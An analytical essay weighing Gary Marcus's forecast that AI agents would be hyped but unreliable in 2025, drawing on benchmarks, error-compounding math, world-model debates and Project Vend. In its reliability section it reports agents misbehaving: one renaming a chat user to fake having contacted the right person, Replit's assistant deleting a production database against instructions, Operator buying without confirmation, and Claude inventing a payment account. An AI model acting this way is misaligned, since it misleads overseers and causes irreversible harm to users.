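# Gary Marcus's prediction that AI agents would be overhyped and unreliable in 2025

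## What AI companies promised for 2025 and what Marcus predicted

At the start of 2025, several of the largest AI companies said that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, would begin to do real jobs that year. On 1 January, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that companies would promote agents all year and that the agents would stay "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. Two weeks later, he said that the kind of agents the industry was describing would probably not arrive this decade.

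Leah Hoffmann noted in her interview with Marcus that he is a professor emeritus at New York University, founded Geometric.AI, a machine learning company that Uber bought, and has written about neural networks since a 1992 monograph on language acquisition. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus argued that about half a trillion dollars had been invested on the premise that making models bigger would by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), a premise he had long doubted.

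### Agents, chatbots and reliability

Suppose someone wants a long weekend in Lisbon. A chatbot will suggest dates, describe neighbourhoods and perhaps list some flights, but she then books the trip herself. An agent would check her calendar, compare fares on an airline's site, type in her name, pay, reserve a hotel for the same nights, and add the flight and hotel to her calendar.

Both use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. Marketplace (2025), introducing a conversation with Marcus, described it as "predicting words in a sequence". In an agent, ordinary software around the LLM (the harness) turns some of the model's text into actions, such as a click, a search or a terminal command. It then feeds the result back so that the model can choose the next step.

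Nobody has agreed on how much a system must do to count as an agent. *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defined agents in January 2025 as systems that "can do work for you independently", and it calls the term "agent" notoriously vague. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) asks for much more. It says agents might shop, book travel, track someone's finances or maintain whole software systems, and should eventually do "anything cognitive that you might ask a human to do". An agent could order groceries without trouble and still fall far short of that.

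An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly, averaged over tasks and runs. A reliable agent must also succeed consistently, keep working after small changes such as a redesigned web page, signal when it is likely to fail, and avoid severe failures. For example, an agent might book nine trips out of ten correctly, but on the tenth buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month and report that all went well. Few people would trust it to buy their tickets, despite its 90% success rate.

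One cause of such failures is hallucination, where an LLM produces a false statement as fluently as a true one. If a chatbot invents a hotel, it wastes the traveller's time, but an agent may plan the rest of the trip around the nonexistent hotel.

### The companies' case

The first agents from the big companies appeared in late 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) listed an experimental agent in Anthropic's Claude, a limited release in Google's Gemini 2.0 and a public preview of Microsoft's Copilot agents. OpenAI did not release its own until 2025, which Altman called the year that "agents will work".

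Altman's best-known statement came on 6 January, in a blog post titled "Reflections". *The Intelligence Revolution*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him as writing that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025, with a material effect on what companies produce. Because he wrote "may" and "first", a few agents doing useful work at a few firms would nearly have been enough, though a material change in output is a fairly demanding claim. A day later, NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dropped the "may" and reported Altman as predicting that agents "will" join the workforce.

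Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run most of this software, omitted the "may". He told the CES trade show on the same day that "AI agents are the new digital workforce" (Seipel, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*). He expected every company's IT department to become a human resources department for agents.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that he thought 2025 would be the year when AI could do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional" can do, a remark Marcus later quoted against him. Amodei's claim was about ability, and a system can sometimes do such work without doing it reliably, so his prediction and Marcus's could both have come true.

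At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, Amodei described "virtual collaborators" that would write and test code, deploy it to a trial environment, message colleagues, draft design documents and check in with a person every so often. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough* reported that he suspected, but was "not promising", that a very strong version would arrive in 2025, perhaps in the first half. TIME reported that at a dinner there, he said he expected the collaborators to work "a lot like a co-worker" and people to argue over whether they were safe or "wreaking havoc".

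Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made the claim easiest to check. In a 21 January interview covered in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he said that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

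Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which sells agents to other businesses. He told a Davos panel that chief executives would from then on manage "not only human workers but also digital workers" (Burleigh, 2025, *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead*). He presented agents more as partners for staff than as replacements. Salesforce aimed to get a billion agents to its customers within a year, a sales target it could meet even if the agents worked badly. Saks, OpenTable and Wiley were already using its technology. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, also recalls Benioff promising a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

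Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI able to do a mid-level coder's work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

Altman then lowered expectations. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, he asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that would "eventually" do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. He wrote that even this agent would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He also expected people to spend their time in 2025 mostly as they had in 2024.

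### The products that followed

OpenAI began small in mid-January by adding "Tasks" to ChatGPT, a feature that let users schedule reminders and news summaries. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) described it as the company's first version of agents.

Operator followed on 23 January for US subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan. It used its own browser, reading screenshots of a page and then typing, clicking and scrolling. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said that users had to take over for logins, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it placed an order or sent an email, and OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions. OpenAI also warned that it had trouble with slideshows and managing calendars, so it would have been unable to handle parts of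 the Lisbon trip. Axios observed in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) that every task in the launch demonstrations was already easy to do without an agent.

Coding agents came out in the same months. Anthropic released Claude Code alongside its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Looking back a year later, Newport mistakenly placed Claude Code, along with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in "previous years". Claude Code at least was released in 2025, so its achievements count when scoring Marcus's prediction for that year.

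On 17 July OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which added a text browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Gmail. It was available to more paying subscribers than Operator had been. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI said the agent could "plan and book travel itineraries", which is the trip-booking case. The agent still asked for permission before actions with real consequences, and OpenAI wrote that it "can still make mistakes".

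### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 in his newsletter. "AI 'Agents' will be endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable," he wrote, "except possibly in very narrow use cases." He gave this prediction "High confidence", the highest of three grades. In the same category, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI in general. With medium confidence, he predicted that companies would keep experimenting with AI but remain tentative about using it in production. In the same post, he recalled his November 2022 prediction that LLMs would not quickly make commercial agents such as Amazon's Alexa much better.

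Marcus made his second forecast in mid-January, the day after OpenAI released Tasks. It was more optimistic than his first about the long term and more pessimistic about the near term. Marcus (2025) wrote that the hype was right in the long term. Everyone would have agents, companies would have "armies of them", and they would be worth trillions because they would eventually do a huge fraction of human knowledge work. He and Huang hardly differed on agents' eventual value. But Marcus did not expect this to happen in 2025 or the following two years, and "probably not this decade", again except in narrow use cases. For 2025 he expected only demos, which would not work very reliably.

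His prediction is unqualified for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and "probably" applies only to the rest of the decade. An agent that met his description in 2027 would therefore prove him wrong, while one that arrived in 2029 would only be something he had called unlikely. He was a little less clear about what he was ruling out. Read strictly, the sentence refers to agents that everyone has and that do a huge share of knowledge work, so it is as much about adoption as engineering. But the rest of the post is about whether anyone can build reliable agents at all, and the natural reading is that he doubted general agents would be reliable enough to do that much work. At Davos, Amodei guessed close to the opposite, that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

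### What there is to judge

The prediction of hype was the safest part. Altman, Huang, Weil and Benioff made most of their statements within about three weeks of it, and the companies had products to sell for the rest of the year. Marcus deserves little credit for foreseeing that they would promote them. But "hype" also implies that the companies claimed more than their products could do, so even this part depends on the claim about reliability.

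Marcus gave no success rate or list of tasks for his claim about agents, and he didn't specify how much human checking was allowed. He did use numbers elsewhere on the same list, predicting that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce and that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had just made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. For agents, he came closest to a definition in a footnote to the mid-January post, where he expected some prompts to work some of the time and others to give strange results, so that it would be "difficult to know in advance what to expect". That concern is about consistency and predictability, so a rising average score would not by itself resolve it.

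Marcus's standard could also be extremely strict. Writing about security in August, he said that an important public system that attackers can beat in 0.001% of attempts "is a mess". If agents had to be that reliable at ordinary tasks, his forecast would have been almost certain to come true, and many human employees would count as unreliable too.

The exception has the same problem, because Marcus never defined "very narrow." Software development could count as narrow because it is a single occupation whose output is unusually easy to check, but it is also a large industry and the one where companies pushed agents hardest. Good coding agents count against the forecast only if programming falls outside the exception, and Marcus did not say beforehand whether it does. Because he qualified the exception with "possibly," he would not have been wrong if agents had failed in narrow uses too.

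The claim that 2025 would bring only demos is harder to defend. By August Marcus agreed that all the big companies had introduced agents, so the claim holds only if a product sold to subscribers still counts as a demo.

Marcus gave his reasons over eight months. His 1 January prediction came with none, unless one counts the items next to it on the list. In mid-January he cited hallucination, for which he saw no principled cure, along with missing common sense, unsound reasoning and a weak grasp of what users intend. In June, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argued that LLMs lack world models, stable internal records of what exists and what state it is in, and that agents suffer from this lack. He added in the August essay that tasks with many steps give an unreliable system many chances to go wrong. The first reports on the year's agents had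 appeared by then, so he had seen some of the results before he offered this explanation. But he had been calling for world models in print since 2019, long before anyone was selling an agent built on an LLM.

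## Would compounding errors and missing world models keep agents unreliable?

Marcus's argument about long tasks is arithmetic, so it is easier to test than his argument about world models. The latter is vaguer, but if he is right, the problem is worse for the companies, because agents would lose track of what they are doing even on fairly short tasks.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99 it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and with p = 0.999 about 90%. The Lisbon trip could easily take a hundred clicks, searches and form entries, so an agent that got 99% of steps right would usually get the trip wrong.

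Marcus made this argument without math in his August 2025 essay. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had presented a mathematical version in a March 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun counted tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM produces one at a time, while Marcus counted steps in a task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from LeCun's assumptions and drew a much more hopeful lesson. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon length, the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

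H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the horizon ten times longer, which supports the companies' case. The last column supports Marcus's case, because the horizon at 99% success is about 69 times shorter than at 50%, whatever the value of p. An agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time can complete only ten-step tasks 99% of the time. The formula does not imply that agents must stay unreliable, but they need very low error rates to be reliable, and only experiments can show whether they have them.

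### Do errors really behave like this?

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

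Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on, whereas pⁿ assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, the largest models they tested were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow wrong sums with more wrong sums. So pⁿ overestimates the reliability of models that answer immediately.

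Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum each model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, did not exceed six. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made roughly one error per 10,000 steps.

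A long sum is a well-defined task, though, and a calculator would do it better. Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found that errors led to more errors in more realistic agent tests, including a simulated shopping test.

The formula's other weakness is that it treats all steps alike. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens determine whether a long text stays correct, because the rest follow from grammar and the preceding text. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 of these important tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right about 60% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens carried that risk, it would almost never be right.

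This answers LeCun's version of the argument fairly well, since LLMs do write coherent documents of many pages. It answers Marcus's version less well. If a fixed share of tokens is important, reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a decline slower than exponential, but they assume, without having measured it, that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. A large share of an agent's steps may also be important, since a wrong date in a booking form matters more than a clumsy synonym.

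Clustered errors can also be harder to remove than random ones. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, and put the winning strategy in the prompt. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking a majority vote over many attempts did not fix these, because a model would keep giving the same wrong answer. Letting the model look several moves ahead helped, because a bad move then led to a contradiction that it could correct. With this method, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, but it failed on any longer than 143 when it had to take each move in isolation.

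The simple formula fits fairly well on real software tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by the time a human would need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that METR's data roughly matched a constant risk of failure for each minute of that human time. Each agent then has a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. The formula also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at a quarter to a sixth, so high reliability may be further off than the formula implies.

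Ord also calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, as METR had found, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks of about an hour. At that pace, agents would reach 99% on those tasks in 2029, which is not far from Marcus's "probably not this decade".

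Ord has since dropped the assumption that risk is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's newer view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but argues that METR's curves cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended the same way every time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Agents apparently fail consistently at particular tasks more than they fail at random. This counts against pⁿ, but it also means a user could learn which tasks not to give an agent. Under strong assumptions, Zhao also finds signs that the risk rises during a task for five leading models, though the result for a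 newer set of METR's data depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

The old formula fits better when researchers generate tasks of different lengths themselves. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which draws on 10,664 runs, pⁿ decay was the best fit for 28 of 36 model-task pairs. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

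### Recovering from mistakes

The least realistic of these assumptions is that one mistake ruins the task. Someone who enters the wrong month when booking a trip can notice the odd fare and go back. LLMs are poor at catching their own mistakes by reasoning alone, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable and sometimes harmful. But agents do get feedback, because the harness returns the result of every action.

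How often agents recover from their own errors varies a lot. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop computer tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. The typical recovery took two steps, though a few took dozens. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected only about 19% of its faulty steps.

If an agent repairs a share r of its errors and the rest are still fatal, its horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Repairing 54.8% of errors a little more than doubles the horizon, and repairing 32.8% makes it about one and a half times as long. Recovery at the rates in these studies therefore helps, but considerably less than cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which would lengthen the horizon tenfold. Matching that gain through recovery alone would require repairing 90% of errors.

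The harness can help an agent recover from its mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that periodically saves both the agent's context and its working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments. The method suits programming, where a saved version restores everything, but it would be of little use to an agent that had already sent an email or bought a non-refundable ticket.

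### What Marcus means by a world model

An agent can correct a mistake only if it has some idea of how things should be, and Marcus thinks LLMs lack this. He defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of entities in some part of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, a video game's record of where each character is, and an ant's running estimate of its position, which lets it walk straight home. In an LLM, nobody can point to the place that holds everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates it. Marcus believes LLMs rely on mimicry, which works except in unusual situations.

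Marcus's main example is chess, because its rules are fixed and widely explained online. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained why. A reader then sent him a game in which ChatGPT had moved its queen over a knight. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to play an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus argues that LLMs can manage the opening because their training data contains so many openings. By the middle of the game, he says, the position is usually new, and without a record of the board they cannot work out which moves are possible.

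In *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), the programmer and blogger yosefk applied the argument to agents. He reported that an LLM had lost track of the chess pieces by move 9, and concluded from such failures that LLMs would never handle large code bases "autonomously", because they would need a model of the program to do so. This prediction is stronger than any Marcus made about coding, and easier to refute.

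### Do LLMs have world models after all?

Illegal moves show that these models tracked the board badly. Marcus goes further and claims that LLMs never form a proper model of anything. That does not follow, because an inaccurate internal record of the board would also produce illegal moves. His claim also fits poorly with a result he concedes in the same essay. In work reported in January 2023, researchers trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the discs from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Marcus calls this the only solid result of its kind he has seen, though he also calls the world model "alleged" and knew of no such result for a more complicated game.

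Researchers have applied the same method to chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a simple classifier to predict, from a network's internal activity, what stands on each of the 64 squares. Accurate predictions would show that the network encodes the position, but it might still choose moves that don't fit that position. Marcus mentions a study by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt that points to such a gap. In that study, LLMs encoded simple facts faithfully but did not express them faithfully.

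The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Marcus's reasoning in 2022, when the dispute was about GPT-3. He thinks that people have "complicated messy thought patterns" which, when they work well, approximate a world model. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. One child proves very little, but if her mistakes are compatible with an immature world model, so are GPT-3's. Alexander suspected that pattern-matching develops into world-modelling as networks grow, though he put his confidence in this near 50-50. Even if he is right, a messy world model that sometimes fails would still make agents unreliable.

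LLMs have since improved at chess, but unevenly. Maxim Saplin, who runs a benchmark called LLM Chess, noted in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com (*Can LLMs Play Chess?*). *LLM Chess* (2025) found a clear gap between reasoning models and other models. In *ChessArena* (2026), however, none of 13 models beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

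In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, the blogger jonathan (2026) posted a Claude-written summary of results from another test, ChessBench. The best model there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost up to 8.5% of its games through an illegal move. If a game lasts 40 moves, that is about one illegal move in 450, so the model was following the board nearly all the time, but its rare errors added up over a game. Claude Opus did far worse. Only 8% of its moves were legal, rising to 73% when it could choose from a list of legal moves. The improvement supports Marcus, but the lack of an internal model of the board cannot explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal, because choosing from a list does not require one. Elo ratings are no guide here, since ChessBench rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and a leaderboard covered by Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, rated it at 1869.

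Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which the research group revised in October 2026, separates choosing a move from remembering the board. Each of its 100 puzzles gives the full position in text, and the solver has to find the single best move. Five human players, most of them strong, scored between 40% and 75% on samples of 20 puzzles. When the benchmark launched in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. Because the models were given the full position, losing track of the board over many moves cannot explain those scores. They had trouble working out what would follow from a move, which is also part of having a world model, though Marcus's definition barely covers it.

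Chess is an odd test, as yosefk admits, because nobody uses LLMs as chess engines and developers have had little reason to improve their play. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what an agent needs, since it consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules by acting. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model, reports that it scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Mimicry doesn't explain this well, because the model had no earlier games to copy. By late 2026 the claim that LLMs never form a world model is very hard to defend, although a model that can form one may not do so every time.

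### Keeping track outside the model

Whether the LLM has a world model may not matter much, since an agent also includes a harness. A harness for chess could store the board in an ordinary program and reject illegal moves, so the agent would never make one even if its LLM proposed one. Stockfish, the chess engine that Marcus holds up as an example, works in roughly this way, with a neural network that evaluates positions and conventional code that tracks the board and generates the moves. Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules or data, and has since counted Claude Code among them.

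By Marcus's definition a database is a world model, so an agent that keeps its bookings in a database would seem to have one. He could answer that "internal" means inside the neural network, but then Stockfish would not have one either. He calls web search only a partial workaround, and he wants world models to be central to a system rather than added on. He also admits in a footnote that a broad enough reading of "state" might include any sort of model. This makes his claim hard to refute, because he could say that an agent with a database lacked a proper world model if it failed and had one if it succeeded.

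Code helps with compounding errors too, because every step a program performs is one fewer for the LLM to get wrong. Pushkin and Abbé point to earlier work in which models that could not reliably list the moves of a long puzzle wrote a short Python function that solved it. Notes help with long jobs. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Astra can keep notes that outlast its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and search what it saw earlier.

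But the LLM still decides what to write down, when to look it up and whether an entry matches the facts. If an agent records the Lisbon hotel under the wrong month, that record can be persistent, stable and updatable and still be wrong. In a bookkeeping test that Marcus cites, errors built up over a year of accounts. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude announced that its small shop would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. Software can check every move on a chessboard and tests can check much of a program, but the agent has to contact the hotel to confirm that it has a booking for May.

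## How reliable agents were in 2025

Researchers who tested agents in 2025 mostly measured success rates, often from a single attempt at each task. Such tests show what agents could do, but not whether they would succeed at the same task again. They are still relevant to Marcus's prediction, because an agent that fails at most office tasks is unreliable for office work, even if it performs consistently.

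### Office work

In August, Marcus cited failure rates of about 70% from an article in *Futurism*. The figure comes from a benchmark in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a software company with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system. The benchmark has 175 tasks in software engineering, administration, finance and other office work. Each task is split into checkpoints and counts as complete only if the agent passes them all. An LLM plays the agent's colleagues, and the agent sometimes has to message them for information.

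Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the twelve models, completing 30.3% of the tasks at an average cost of about $4 per task. GPT-4o completed 8.6%. Marcus understated the result when he wrote of 70% failure "on some tasks", because 70% was the best model's failure rate across all the tasks. With partial credit, Gemini scored 39.3%, which implies that it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

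The models did better at software engineering than at administration, finance and data science, where many completed no tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train and test their models heavily on code, while companies keep their administrative records private. Some failures were trivial. One agent could not close a welcome pop-up. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and stopped as if it had finished. A third could not find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. That is worse than an ordinary failure, because anyone glancing at the chat would think the agent had contacted the right person.

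Nobody measured how well people would do on these tasks, so it is unclear how far the agents were from an average employee. Xu and colleagues also describe the tasks as fairly straightforward, and the agents' scores don't measure whether an agent would complete the same 30% on a second attempt. Models from late 2025 still had trouble with other office tasks. In *Finch*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on finance and accounting work from real businesses, and GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the assignments.

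The bookkeeping test that Marcus cited is closer to his argument about compounding errors. Penrose, a New York company, asked models to close the books of a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue, using one year of its financial data. According to the trade publication ifa, a certified accountant provided the baseline. Marcus reported that the models' errors tended to compound. Bookkeeping is especially prone to this because a wrong balance carries over into the next month unless someone finds it. The test covered only one company, and Penrose ran it before ChatGPT agent came out, though Marcus doubted that the new product would have done much better.

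OpenAI published its own test results when it released ChatGPT agent in July. On a test of editing spreadsheets, the agent scored 45.5% when it could change the files directly, against 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. As the human score shows, a worker can fail a quarter of a benchmark's tasks and still be useful. On OpenAI's internal test of professional assignments, experts judged the agent's work to be at least as good as a skilled human's in roughly half the cases. That is impressive, but the figure doesn't show how bad the work was in the other half. OpenAI evidently did not trust the agent to work alone, since it required users to watch the agent during tasks such as sending emails and trained it to refuse bank transfers.

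### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent on a whole job instead of a list of tasks. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from a wholesaler and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claude for the job, but thought better tools and instructions would prevent many of these mistakes.

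A follow-up post in December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reported that the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the old model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had a database of customers and orders. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, and counted this among the most effective changes. A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it denied.

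The shop still needed a great deal of human help beyond restocking the fridge. Both agents were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claude tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic's employees often tried to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop might have had fewer such episodes. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and the employees gradually tired of asking for discounts. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

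### Tests and anecdotes

Besides TheAgentCompany and the Penrose benchmark, Marcus's August essay cited one other systematic test, a security exercise reported by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon. In it, 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the most secure system. The exercise measured resistance to deliberate manipulation, though, and an agent that is easy to trick can still do ordinary work well.

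The rest of Marcus's evidence was anecdote and opinion. He cited disappointed customers of an agent called Manus, an MIT professor's warning about code that would be hard to maintain, a complaint on Reddit from someone in the industry, and an AI enthusiast who could not find a use for ChatGPT agent. Marcus picked examples that supported him, but some people with good reason to be more positive agreed. Goldman (2025) reported in *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* that Sherwin Wu, the head of engineering for OpenAI's API, told a conference in Berkeley that he did not think agents had "really lived up to their promise". Several speakers there also pointed to "narrow wins" in areas such as coding.

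Anecdotes can also change in the retelling. Newport wrote that ChatGPT agent struggled "futilely" for fourteen minutes with a drop-down menu on a property site. The example came from his New Yorker article, *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025*, which tells the story just after quoting a review of the agent. The quoted words match Artificial Corner's *My honest review of ChatGPT agent*. That reviewer had to intervene once, but after about 20 minutes the agent had collected data on 13 homes and exported it to a spreadsheet. He checked the data against the site and found no errors. If this was the same run, the agent was slow and needed help but finished the task.

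*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database (the kind that a live service runs on) despite instructions not to. The paper also mentions that OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm, although OpenAI had designed it to ask.

These incidents show that severe failures happened, but not how often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) makes the general point that a count of incidents becomes a failure rate only if someone also records the exposure, such as the number of hours worked or tools used. Nobody has published how many databases Replit's assistant worked on without deleting them, so its failure rate could have been high or very low. Even a very low rate might be unacceptable for a mistake as serious as deleting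 a database.

### Coding

Agents were considerably better at programming. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem from a real open-source project and runs tests on its solution. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, while participants in a forecasting survey had expected 88%. The group's own scenario, AI 2027, had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5%. The share of failures still fell by about a third over the year, from 28% to 19%. An agent that fails this often can be useful to a programmer, but it is risky to use its solutions without checking each one.

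By early September, the coding agent Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. These figures are strong evidence that programmers found it useful, but weak evidence that it was reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person usually reviews a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, which has allowed these assistants to spread despite their mistakes. When an agent handles refunds without supervision, its mistakes take effect before anyone can catch them.

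Popular tools do not necessarily save time either. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The trial measured productivity rather than how often the tools were wrong, and the delay may have come from checking and correcting bad code or from writing instructions and waiting for answers. The trial also did not cover the better agents released later that year. AI Futures Project contrasts the result with a more recent survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate of their coding speed-up was twofold. The survey covered a different setting and relied on estimates from people whose employer sells a coding agent, whereas METR compared actual working times.

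METR's time horizons are more informative about reliability because METR calculates them for different success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was one hour at 50% success but roughly 10 to 15 minutes at 80%, so someone who would accept only one failure in five had to give it much shorter tasks.

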